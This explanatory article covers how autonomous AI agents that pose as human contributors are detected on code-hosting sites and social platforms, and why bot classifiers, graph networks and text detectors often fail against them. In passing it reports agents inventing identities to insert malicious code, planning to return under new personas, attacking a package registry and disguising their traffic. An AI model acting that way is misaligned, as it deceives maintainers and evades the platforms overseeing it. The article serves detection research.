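# Identifying autonomous AI agents that pose as independent contributors on public platforms

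## What it means for an AI agent to pass as an independent contributor

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents now hold accounts on social networks, code-hosting sites and volunteer projects. On GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review each other's code, such an account might have an ordinary name, a portrait and half a year of activity. The agent reads a project's list of known bugs, writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that a project maintainer must accept or refuse. When the maintainer asks why the change touches a second file, the agent gives a sensible answer under the same name, and no person reads it before it is sent. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts how volunteers at the plotting library matplotlib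 had to deal with an agent of unknown ownership in February 2026.

An AI agent passes as an independent contributor when other people count its account as another person with their own judgement, rather than as an extension of the agent's operator. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it its goal. The account's persona is the name, history, opinions and writing style that it presents as one person's.

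Groups rely on knowing how many separate people hold a view. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that a crowd's pooled judgement can beat that of experts only if its members judge independently, so people will overestimate the value of agreement among seemingly separate speakers who are run by one controller. Software projects have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a second endorsement of a change adds something only if it comes from a second person. In a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent invented online identities while trying to get malicious code into a real project.

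### Four questions about one account

People discussing these accounts tend to conflate four questions: whether a machine wrote the text, whether software operates the account, whether a person directs what the account does, and whether the account misleads others about being independent. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others.

| Account | Machine-written text | Automated | A person directs each action | Misleads about independence |
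|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who translates their own posts with AI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Labelled news bot that reposts headlines | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paid troll who writes under invented names | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled coding agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unlabelled agent with a human persona | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Machine-written text is weak evidence of deception. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues see a possible benefit in people openly using AI to overcome a lack of time or of fluency in a language. In a murkier case, Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, suspects in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that many contributors now ask Anthropic's model Claude to pick out projects, find problems in them and write the fixes. These contributors overstate their skill and their interest in the project, but each is still one real person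 using their own account.

Automation is just as loosely linked to deceit. A social bot is an account on a social platform that uses software to produce its posts or actions, and many are open about it. GitHub labels some automated accounts as bots, including dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside code that a project uses. Conversely, the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted under fabricated profiles, which journalists regularly called "Russian bots". In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) proposed keeping "social bot" for automated accounts and "sockpuppet" for false identities that people run by hand. They could not clearly classify accounts that combine automation with human control, often called cyborgs, because there is no agreed threshold for how much automation makes a person's account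 a cyborg or how much human involvement means an account is no longer a bot.

The degree to which a person directs an agent also varies. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels, from least to most autonomous. At the first, people use models to write, translate or vary their messages. At the second, people still largely direct sets of synthetic personas. At the third, groups of agents adjust their messages and targets to the response, with less supervision. At the fourth, which is speculative, agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves. The paper warns against mistaking coordination for autonomy, since a large set of accounts can promote the same message because its operator scheduled it. As of October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues knew of no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were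 running influence operations at scale, and they expected mixed teams of people and models to come first.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how far humans were directing the accounts on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and reserved posting for AI agents. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a framework that activates an agent at set intervals, typically of four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while one that a person also prompts at odd moments should post less regularly. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Li classed the 15.3% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced. The rest fell in between.

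Some outside evidence supports that reading. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and each agent then needed a person to reconnect it. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, against 36.9% overall. But promotional wording and other signs of human prompting showed no relationship to the timing classes, and hosting faults or the operator's configuration of the agent can also cause irregular posting. The percentages are best treated as a rough sorting. Moltbook also allowed the reverse of the usual deception, with people posing as agents. Security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the exposed system let people post as any agent.

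Only the question of whether an account is independent concerns honesty. An inauthentic account misleads others about who runs it or whether it is independent, and it may or may not be automated. When several accounts work together and hide the connection, platforms and researchers call this coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The distinction between automation and authenticity predates language-model agents. *Opinion Manipulation on Farsi Twitter* (2022) classified users separately by automation, authenticity and manipulation.

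Studies of code-hosting sites can mistake agents for people when they rely on disclosure. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) describes agents that leave open traces. Some work through one registered bot account. Others put a signature in the message that accompanies each change, as the coding service Replit did in 385,668 changes. Users of the tool Aider add its name to their own, and the paper found 355 developers who had done so. Developers also submit agent-written code under their own accounts with no label, as *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) notes. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) first identifies known agent accounts, then bots by tag, username or a published list, and classes all remaining accounts as human, so an undisclosed agent counts as a person. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of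 the supposedly human pull requests in AIDev, a widely used dataset, mention help from an agent.

### What keeps a persona consistent

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the software around it has to maintain the persona. The software starts a session on a schedule and gives the model a stored description of the character, notes from earlier sessions and whatever is new on the site. The model produces a reply or an action, a tool carries it out through the account's log-in, and the software saves a note for next time. On Moltbook, the character description was stored in a file named SOUL.md. A model can take in only so much text at once, and *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) identifies this limit and periodic waking as likely influences on how agents converse. An agent may contradict an old conversation if its notes omit it.

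According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, most bots of the 2010s ran on hard-coded scripts that posted prepared messages or copied other users in predictable ways, and they could not hold a conversation. Investigators could therefore find them by looking for the same text on many accounts, uniform posting rhythms and shared technical details, all of which are unlikely among unconnected people.

An AI agent can write a new message in reply to each one it receives, so it doesn't need to repeat stock sentences. Memory lets it refer to the account's own past, and because it can react to events, it doesn't have to post on a fixed schedule. According to *TRACE-Bot* (2026), conventional detectors can therefore no longer rely on fixed account features, steady behaviour over time, or the expected differences between human and automated language. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also expect varied wording and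 timing to evade detectors that look for synchronized activity, though they base this on what agents are capable of, not on measurements.

Agents still behave with some regularity. A regular waking schedule links an agent's sessions, and Li's timing method depends on it. Coding agents also describe their changes in characteristic ways, which *AgenTag* could still detect after removing the explicit signatures.

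### Who can see which signals

Ordinary users, maintainers and most academics work from public posts, profiles, timestamps, follower lists and, on code-hosting sites, the full record of proposed changes. An account's long and honest record does not prove who is using it today. In May 2026, an AI system worked through the account of an established Fedora Project contributor, who said his credentials had been compromised (Fedora Project, 2026).

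Platforms can see technical data as well as the public record. Gorwa and Guilbeault list network addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints (the combination of settings that marks out one device) as data that outside researchers lack. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) shows how useful such data can be, using figures from the security company Cequence. A consumer AI agent was visiting a telecom carrier's website while identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser. When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of the agent's traffic using it went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, as would be expected if a single company were updating a fleet of machines. Detecting this pattern required the site's own logs and a comparison with its human customers, because it wasn't visible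 in any individual visit. Technical data can also mislead. Careful operators can falsify network addresses, and in the same report, attackers testing stolen usernames and passwords made 414,210 visits to a marketplace under the name of a well-known AI agent.

When customers use a model on the servers of its provider, the company that develops the model and supplies it to others, the provider can see the instructions that set up a persona and the text the model produced. These records are the closest thing to direct evidence of what an operator intended. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, did not have the model's written reasoning and had to base their attribution on software packages that anyone could download. An operator who keeps logs has a view similar to the provider's. Because AISI was running the agent in its own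 test, Scientific American could report that the agent had considered returning under a new identity, a plan the maintainer had no way to read.

A model provider does not necessarily know which accounts post its model's output, and the platform hosting an account does not see the prompts. Linking prompts to accounts requires the companies to share data. If the operator runs an open model on their own hardware, there may be no provider able to check the prompts. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voice of an assigned persona, though nobody has tested such models in a real coordinated campaign.

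### How to read a detector's results

A classifier is a program that scores each account or message for how likely it is to belong to a class, such as "bot". Whoever uses it picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. Recall is the share of accounts in the class that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of real people it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the class. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

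Researchers often report AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random bot above a random human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC does not reflect how common bots are, which strongly affects what share of flagged accounts are bots.

Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 accounts are agents. A detector with 90% recall finds 9,000 of the 10,000. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 people. Precision is 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%, so more than five in six of the flagged accounts belong to people. Cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detector flags only 990 people, which lifts precision to about 90% with no improvement in recall. In general, with base rate *b* (the share of accounts that are agents), recall *r* and false positive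 rate *f*:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table applies the formula at 90% recall.

| Share of accounts that are agents | Precision at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

The same detector, with the same AUC, can have different precision at different base rates. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about defences against deepfake fraud, and recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates because the true one is rarely known. No one has a reliable base rate for agents that pose as people. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth, but those estimates cover fake accounts of every kind, and the share on a small software project could be far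 higher or zero.

Counting the accounts that a detector flags does not reliably show how many are bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) examined Botometer, for years the standard academic tool for scoring Twitter accounts. One version of its score assumed that roughly half of all accounts were bots, and another assumed 15%. Researchers then used such scores to estimate how many bots there were, which the paper calls circular reasoning. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts verified as bots or humans and found its scores imprecise, especially for languages other than English.

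Recall and the false positive rate are less reliable than their decimal places suggest, because both depend on the test accounts being labelled correctly. If one in twenty pull requests labelled "human" had an agent's help, a detector that correctly flags that help will have those flags counted as false positives.

The precision a detector needs depends on what happens after it flags an account. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two types of error as unequal, with missed bots letting harm grow and false alarms eroding users' trust. Precision of 15% is enough for a maintainer who responds to a flag by asking the contributor a question, but a platform that deletes flagged accounts needs either higher precision or a person to review each case. Checks can also be reserved for important moments, such as when an account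 requests permission to approve other people's changes. If agents are more common among those requests than among accounts at large, the same detector will have higher precision there.

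## Bot classifiers tested on labelled and simulated accounts

An account classifier scores a whole account from its profile, activity, text and connections. Researchers developed most of these classifiers on Twitter accounts from the 2010s. An AI agent with a persona also has a profile, a posting record and followers, so the same methods can score it. How reliable those scores are depends on what the classifiers learned from the older accounts.

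### From labelled accounts to a score

Researchers test bot classifiers on accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) reviews the public datasets for Twitter. In most of them, the researchers or paid crowd workers looked at each account and decided which label to give it. Other teams bought fake followers from online sellers and labelled them as bots, labelled every account that had posted a link from a public blacklist as a bot, or used celebrity accounts as the human examples.

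Software then converts each account into a row of numbers called features. Profile features include the account's age, whether it has a biography, and how many digits its username contains. Activity features include posts per day and the gaps between posts. Text features range from the number of links in a post to a language model's numerical summary of the wording. Network features cover the account's followers, the accounts it follows, and the links among them.

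A learning algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the two labels. A common choice is a random forest, which consists of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is built from a different random sample of the accounts and applies a short chain of yes/no tests, such as whether the account is older than two years and whether it has more than fifty followers. The share of trees that classify an account as a bot can serve as its score. To measure performance, researchers score labelled accounts that they held back from training. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts and repeat the test five times, holding back a different part each time.

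Botometer, first released as BotOrNot, uses this method and produces a score between 0 and 1. Its developers reported an AUC of about 0.94. They later trained separate classifiers for spammers, fake followers and other types of bot, and combined the results. In July 2020, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found 918 Google Scholar results that mentioned the tool under either name.

Three datasets come up repeatedly in this literature. Cresci-2017 contains 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots. Some of the bots are fake followers or crude spammers, and others are "social spambots" that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome, a phone app or products on Amazon. Katyal's *Account-history features for social bot detection* (2026) reports that operators had designed the social spambots to look human, and that earlier classifiers did much worse on them. Researchers built TwiBot-20 by starting from well-known users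 and following their connections outward, covering 229,573 users and about 33 million tweets. The labelled part that Hays and colleagues analysed has 8,278 accounts. TwiBot-22 has close to a million labelled accounts, but *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes detectors' low scores on it to weak labelling, in which automatic rules or models supply most of the labels.

### How a graph neural network uses neighbours

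The TwiBot datasets record who follows whom, so researchers could use them to test graph neural networks. These networks treat each account as a point and each follow, reply or repost as a link between two points. Each account starts with a row of features. The network averages the rows of the account's neighbours, multiplies that average by weights set during training, and adds the result to a weighted version of the account's own row. A second round adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. The network then converts the account's final row into a score.

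Some versions treat all links alike. Others, known as heterogeneous networks, keep separate weights for each kind of link, and one round of such a network can take this form:

new *h*(*v*) = σ( *W*₀ *h*(*v*) + Σ*ᵣ* *W*ᵣ *m*ᵣ(*v*) )

Here *h*(*v*) is the current row for account *v*, *m*ᵣ(*v*) is the average of the rows for accounts linked to *v* by relation *r* (such as "follows" or "replies to"), the *W*s are the trained weights, and σ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.

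Judged on its own features, an account that is three weeks old and has 40 followers could easily belong to a real newcomer. But if nearly all of those followers are also a few weeks old and follow the same handful of accounts, its averaged row will look much like the rows of known botnets. Researchers like the method because an operator can write any biography or post but has less control over which real people follow or answer the account. On TwiBot-20, however, the advantage was small. In tests by Qiao and colleagues, a heterogeneous network called BotRGCN classified 86.8% of accounts correctly, compared with 85.0% for a random forest that ignored the links.

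### How much of the score comes from the dataset

Hays and colleagues suspected that near-perfect scores reflected how researchers had gathered the accounts. They replaced the complicated classifiers with single decision trees that applied at most four yes/no tests to each account, and compared the results with the best published ones. They also trained a random forest on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. This was an out-of-distribution test, because the detector had not been trained on accounts of that kind. They measured performance on it by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans correctly identified. Guessing scores 50%.

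| Dataset | Yes/no tests in a row | Accuracy of the simple tree | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | about 100% | 84% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| Caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| Gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| RTbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

One of the tests that worked alone on Cresci-2017 was whether the account had used the word "earthquake". The humans in the dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had tweeted about earthquakes and asked them for details. Those who answered were certainly human, so the dataset's humans were people who had tweeted about earthquakes. On TwiBot-20, the single test was whether the account had Twitter's verification badge. The crawl had started with well-known users, who tend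 to follow each other, and the researchers had automatically labelled every verified account as human.

The tests on left-out datasets give more reason to doubt that a classifier would work on new accounts. Balanced accuracy was between 52% and 57% on six of the ten datasets. It was clearly better mainly where the left-out dataset shared accounts with the others or came from a team that had collected them in a similar way. Combining datasets by type of bot is unlikely to help much, since a simple decision tree could identify which of seven datasets a spam account came from with 97% accuracy. One reason for caution is that Hays and colleagues used only four counts (followers, accounts followed, posts and list memberships) in the cross-dataset tests, so that every dataset had the same features. They thought it implausible that more elaborate models would transfer much better, but did not test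 the richer features that Botometer uses.

Cresci and colleagues, who created Cresci-2017, replied that Hays and colleagues had at first guessed the wrong source for the human accounts. The reply named the correct source, another disaster study with overlapping authors, which confirmed the earthquake connection. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2025), the journal version of the reply, criticises widespread biases, hyped results and misconceptions in the field. The dispute is therefore more about who has misread what than about whether published claims have gone beyond the evidence.

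Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer from a user's perspective, on cases that should have been easy. They paired the official accounts of elected politicians with bots that were mostly self-declared. The AUC was 0.93 for American politicians, close to what the developers had reported, but 0.76 to 0.77 for German politicians. They then resampled all their accounts so that 15% were bots and applied a score cutoff of 0.76, which an earlier study of German elections had used. Of the flagged accounts, 41% were human, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When the German politicians were the only humans in the sample, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. Over three months of daily measurement, 27% of the newly collected bots scored above the cutoff on some days and below it on others, so a study that scored accounts on a single day might not get the same result a week later.

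Botometer's developers objected that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had checked the 27 politicians with scores above the cutoff and found one plausible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went to Twitter automatically. Most of the others had not been tweeting. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that a later version of Botometer performed better overall, but thought it still lacked adequate training data for other languages. Another weakness of the test is that a classifier trained mainly on spammers may never have learned to recognise bots that post computer-generated art, which a person can identify at a glance.

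Hays and colleagues took the labels in the datasets as correct, but Gallwitz and Kreil checked individual accounts by hand and reported many humans among those that popular datasets label as bots. People who label accounts by eye also mistake bots for humans. Qiao and colleagues cite a test by the Cresci-2017 team in which crowd workers classified fewer than 24% of the social spambots correctly. This second kind of error matters more for AI agents, because a convincing persona is the sort of account an annotator would mark as human, and a classifier trained on that label would learn to classify similar accounts as human.

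### Account history as a defence against better text

Katyal makes the most optimistic recent argument for the older methods. An operator with a language model can rewrite any post at almost no cost, but can't change the account's registration date or the record of its activity since then. Katyal reasons that account history might be enough by itself if text features lose their value.

The test used 2,432 Twitter accounts. Human reviewers had labelled 1,387 of them as human and 1,045 as bots. Katyal computed 24 history features, covering daily rates of activity over the account's lifetime, follower counts and ratios, how complete the profile was, the structure of the username, and the ratio of posts to likes. For comparison, Katyal also computed 12 content features from the biography and one sampled post, such as length and the numbers of links, hashtags and exclamation marks.

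In five-fold cross-validation, a random forest reached an AUC of 0.977 with the history features, 0.830 with the content features, and 0.981 with both. The difference between the combined model and history alone is very small but statistically significant in the paper's own test on 730 held-out accounts (*p* = 0.008), although Katyal calls the two statistically indistinguishable. On the same accounts, the history model wrongly flagged 3.4% of humans and missed 11.8% of bots, while the content model wrongly flagged 13.0% of humans and missed 32.2% of bots.

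Katyal then simulated operators whose bots write more like humans. When an automatic procedure changed the bots' posts so that their surface statistics resembled those of human posts, the content model's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In a harsher test, which replaced the bots' content values with values drawn from the human accounts, it fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history model's AUC stayed at 0.981 in both tests.

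That last number could not have changed, because none of the 24 history features depends on the wording of a post and the experiment altered only wording. The experiment therefore doesn't test how these features would perform against an operator who also alters the account's history. The comparison also put content at a disadvantage, because the content model only counted surface marks in one post and a biography. Its 0.830 is little evidence of how well methods that read many messages from the same account would perform. The rewriting did not use a language model.

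The sample raises a different doubt because the humans in it were much more prominent than the bots. The data come from 2017 and 2018, when Twitter gave its verification badge mainly to public figures, and 46% of the humans had one, against 1% of the bots. Katyal found that removing the group of features containing the badge lowered the AUC by only 0.001, so the model performed almost as well without it. But many other features also reflect prominence. A typical human account had about 9,800 followers and a typical bot about 175 (converted from the logarithms in the paper). The humans' accounts were also about 2.7 years older on average. A model could do very well on these data by separating established, well-known accounts from obscure recent ones, but it would then misclassify an ordinary person who joined last year as a bot.

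Even if the error rates carried over to ordinary users, the model's precision would be only about 21% where 1% of accounts are bots. Katyal also ran the model on a public sample of 100 accounts from TwiBot-20. It scored 16 of them above 0.5 and gave the highest scores to accounts with long strings of digits in their names and almost no followers. The sample had no labels to show how many of the 16 were bots.

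Katyal concedes that the age features will fail against accounts whose operators patiently build up ordinary-looking activity, and that detecting stolen accounts requires looking for a sudden change in behaviour, which the model does not measure. These cases matter most here, because an agent that keeps one persona for a year acquires a year of history, and an AI system that worked through the account of an established Fedora contributor had a real person's history behind it. Age and followers are still hard to fake for accounts that an operator creates in bulk and uses within days. Katyal's advice that platforms check how their detectors perform with the text features removed is sound.

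### Tests on accounts run by language models

Katyal writes that there was no public, hand-labelled dataset of confirmed language-model bots to test on. Fox8-23, which comes close, contains 1,140 Twitter accounts from a botnet that appeared to use ChatGPT. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) identified the accounts through simple rules and manual checking. Such botnets are rarely found, so other researchers have simulated bot accounts instead.

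Qiao and colleagues built BotSim for this purpose. They collected a year of posts and comments, to June 2024, from six news forums on Reddit and used 1,907 of the accounts as human examples. They then added 1,000 simulated accounts run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each simulated account had an assigned age, education and political leaning, a memory of its own earlier posts, and a store of real news articles. Its task was to spread disinformation about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and about American politics while also joining in general discussion. At each step, the software gave the model new content from the forum, and the model chose whether to post, comment or keep browsing. The researchers designed the accounts to resemble real users in their profiles, text and interactions. They ran eleven detectors on the resulting dataset, BotSim-24, and on five older datasets, training and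 testing each detector within one dataset at a time. The table gives the accuracy of five of the detectors.

| Detector and what it uses | Cresci-2017 | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, profile and activity | 89.1% | 85.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Recurrent neural network, text | 89.3% | 71.3% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa language model, text and profile | 96.2% | 85.1% | 72.6% | 67.6% |
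| Graph network, all links alike | no link data | 77.2% | 78.3% | 72.7% |
| BotRGCN, separate weights by kind of link | no link data | 86.8% | 79.6% | 89.9% |

Because 66% of the accounts in BotSim-24 are human, labelling every account human would give 66% accuracy. The text-based detectors scored close to that, and the random forest did modestly better at 75.7%. Only the graph networks with separate link weights performed nearly as well as they usually do, and BotRGCN did better on the simulated agents than on the real bots in TwiBot-20.

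Qiao and colleagues first took this as a sign that human relationships are hard for a language model to imitate, but also identified a flaw that could produce the same result. The human comments had been recorded beforehand, so simulated accounts could reply to people but no person ever replied to a simulated account, and a graph network can detect that absence. In samples of the same size from three older datasets, links from humans to bots made up 0%, 14.7% and 2.4% of all links, so the pattern does occur among real bots. It is less likely for an agent that people mistake for a fellow contributor and reply to. When the researchers reversed some of the links so that humans seemed to be replying to bots, the accuracy of two graph networks dropped, then recovered as the proportion of reversed links increased.

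*TRACE-Bot* reports far better results on the same kind of account, with accuracy of 98.46% on Fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24. The detector has two parts. One uses GPT-2, an early language model, to turn the words in an account's profile into a numerical summary. The other takes in profile statistics, a measure of how repetitive the account's sequence of posts, reposts and replies is, and the output of two programs that estimate whether a machine wrote each message. A small neural network combines the two parts into a score. The paper also reports results with some of the data removed.

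| Data used | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, activity and messages | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Profile and activity | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Activity and messages | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Messages only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Activity only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

Profile data alone did as well as the full system on one dataset and better on the other. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that detection needs all three kinds of data. The scores may instead reflect how the datasets were built, a concern Hays and colleagues raised about older datasets. The humans in the Fox8-23 test came from collections made in 2019 or before, while the botnet was discovered in 2023. Account creation time is one of the profile features, so if many of the bot accounts were created after 2019, the date alone would separate them from every human in the data. In BotSim-24, GPT-4o-mini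 wrote all the usernames and descriptions of the simulated accounts, so a detector that reads profile text could score 99% by recognising how that one model writes profiles. Neither explanation has been tested, but training a simple decision tree on the profile data would be a quick test.

*TRACE-Bot* may also have mishandled BotSim-24. It lists 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots, roughly the reverse of what Qiao and colleagues describe. If the labels are swapped, overall accuracy is unaffected, but the reported precision and recall describe how well the system finds humans rather than bots. The paper's three versions of BotRGCN also reach at most 69% on BotSim-24, where Qiao and colleagues got 89.9%. This gap of about 20 points suggests that data preparation and detector setup can matter as much as the choice of detector. Xiong and colleagues similarly attribute reports of detection accuracy above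 98% to specific benchmarks and controlled settings.

The strong results of graph networks may also be specific to one simulation. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that graph networks were about 60% to 77% accurate on its GraphMind dataset, compared with 73% to 90% on BotSim-24. However, the BotSim-24 figures are identical to those of Qiao and colleagues, so they may come from a different training set-up.

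### How simulated accounts differ from real ones

How useful all these results are depends on how realistic the simulated accounts are. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) simulated a dispute among fans over the winner of an invented song contest, with 45,745 accounts posting 77,037 tweets. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote the text, and a conventional network formula determined who interacted with whom, favouring accounts from the same community or with the same storyline. They compared the simulated accounts with their earlier measurements of about 200 million users of X (formerly Twitter), whom they had sorted into bots and humans.

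The simulated accounts resembled neither real bots nor real humans. They used "I", "me" and similar words 1.38 times per post, while real bots and humans both averaged about 0.7. They used almost no emotional language, with 0.003 positive words per post against 2.88 for real bots and 3.10 for humans, and practically no insults or swearing, which Ng and Carley attribute to the model's safety training. They used nearly four times as many hashtags as humans and mentioned other accounts less often. Their network formed star-shaped clusters that somewhat resembled the network around a real bot, but the accounts scored far lower than real bots or humans on numerical measures of connectedness. An existing detector gave them an average bot score of 0.36 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43, so it rated some as clear bots and many others as humans.

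Ng and Carley conclude that detectors relying on the usual emotional and linguistic cues will miss such accounts, and that the unusual values offer new cues. The second conclusion is less secure because the values depend on the set-up. More detailed instructions to the model brought the averages closer to those of real users, although most gaps remained. The formula determined the network measures, as Ng and Carley acknowledge, so these would have been the same whichever model wrote the posts. They also used only one model, on its least variable setting. A detector trained to look for flat, hashtag-heavy posts would be learning features specific to this simulation.

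### What simulations can say about deployed agents

The main advantage of a simulation is that its labels are correct, because the researchers created the agent accounts themselves. Annotators of real accounts have to guess, and releasing hundreds of disguised agents onto a live site to get reliable labels would be hard to justify. Any simulated agent that a detector misses is therefore a real error. This makes failures in simulation more informative than successes. The text detectors in the BotSim tests could not recognise accounts run by a small model from 2024, and there is little reason to expect them to do better against the much stronger models available in late 2026. A success may depend on conditions that deployed agents don't share, such as profiles that all come from one model or a forum where no human ever replies.

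BotSim-24 and the Fox8-23 test provide little evidence about how often a detector would mistake real people for bots. Researchers selected and filtered the human accounts, and agents make up a third of the accounts in BotSim-24 and half of those in the Fox8-23 test. A detector could do well on both and still wrongly flag large numbers of newcomers, people writing in a second language or people who rarely post. Measuring that error requires a sample of ordinary accounts from the site and period where the detector will be used.

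Simulated agents also run only briefly and in sheltered conditions. BotSim simulates a long stretch of forum time quickly, so its accounts do not spend months acquiring followers, arguing with people who remember them, or coming back after a moderator has removed them. Their operators never see which accounts get caught, so they do not adapt. All of the tests so far concern Twitter, Reddit or an imitation of one of them, and a project maintainer judging a stranger's pull request has different evidence, such as the code and the discussion around it.

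These datasets label each account "bot" or "human" and have no category for deception, so even a classifier with a perfect score on them would detect only whether software runs an account.

A more convincing test would train a detector on one source of agents and test it on another. *TRACE-Bot* varied the amount of training data and the proportion of bots, but always trained and tested within the same dataset. Training on BotSim-24 and testing on Fox8-23 would at least show whether the detector had learned any features shared by simulated Reddit agents and a real Twitter botnet. Researchers also need data on deployed agents of known origin and on ordinary users from the same months. They depend on the platforms for this, and Hays and colleagues urged platforms to release rich data with reliable labels.

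## Detecting machine-written text across an account's messages

In the BotSim tests, classifiers that relied mainly on text did little better than calling every account human. Researchers and companies also build text detectors, which only judge whether a language model wrote a given passage. An investigator can use such a detector to score every message an account has posted and combine the scores.

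### How text detectors work

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and then choosing one. Some detectors run this process over a finished text. They record the probability *p* that a model gives to each word, given the words before it, and average the results over the *n* words:

surprise = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(word *i* | earlier words)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a language model gives to the words in a text. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests machine writing.

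Plain subjects and formulaic phrases also lower perplexity, whoever wrote them, and newer methods are designed to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares a text's probability with that of altered versions of the same text. Binoculars runs the text through two similar models and divides its perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions are according to the other. These methods need no training examples, although someone has to choose the cutoff score for classifying a text as machine-written. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) explains that many of them work best with access to the model that wrote the text, which an outside investigator rarely has.

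The other approach is to train a detector on examples. Developers collect human and machine texts, ideally in pairs on the same subject, and adjust a small language model until it can distinguish them. The detector can pick up differences that no formula describes. It can also learn accidental features of its training data, and it may fail on text from models released later.

To watermark text, a model's provider slightly changes how often the model chooses certain words, and a matching detector checks for the altered frequencies. This helps only if the provider has applied the watermark and the text reaches readers largely intact. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* cites studies in which paraphrasing greatly reduced detection accuracy, and notes that text from open models may carry no watermark.

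All these methods are less reliable on short posts. One unusual name can shift an average taken over a dozen words. Short replies also leave little room for choice, since a person and a model might both answer a favour with "thank you". *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), a study of machine-written text on Reddit, analysed only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), because detection is more reliable on longer text. This reduced the collection from 38.1 million comments to 9.0 million, so a detector with the same minimum couldn't assess most of the comments collected.

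### A botnet that gave itself away

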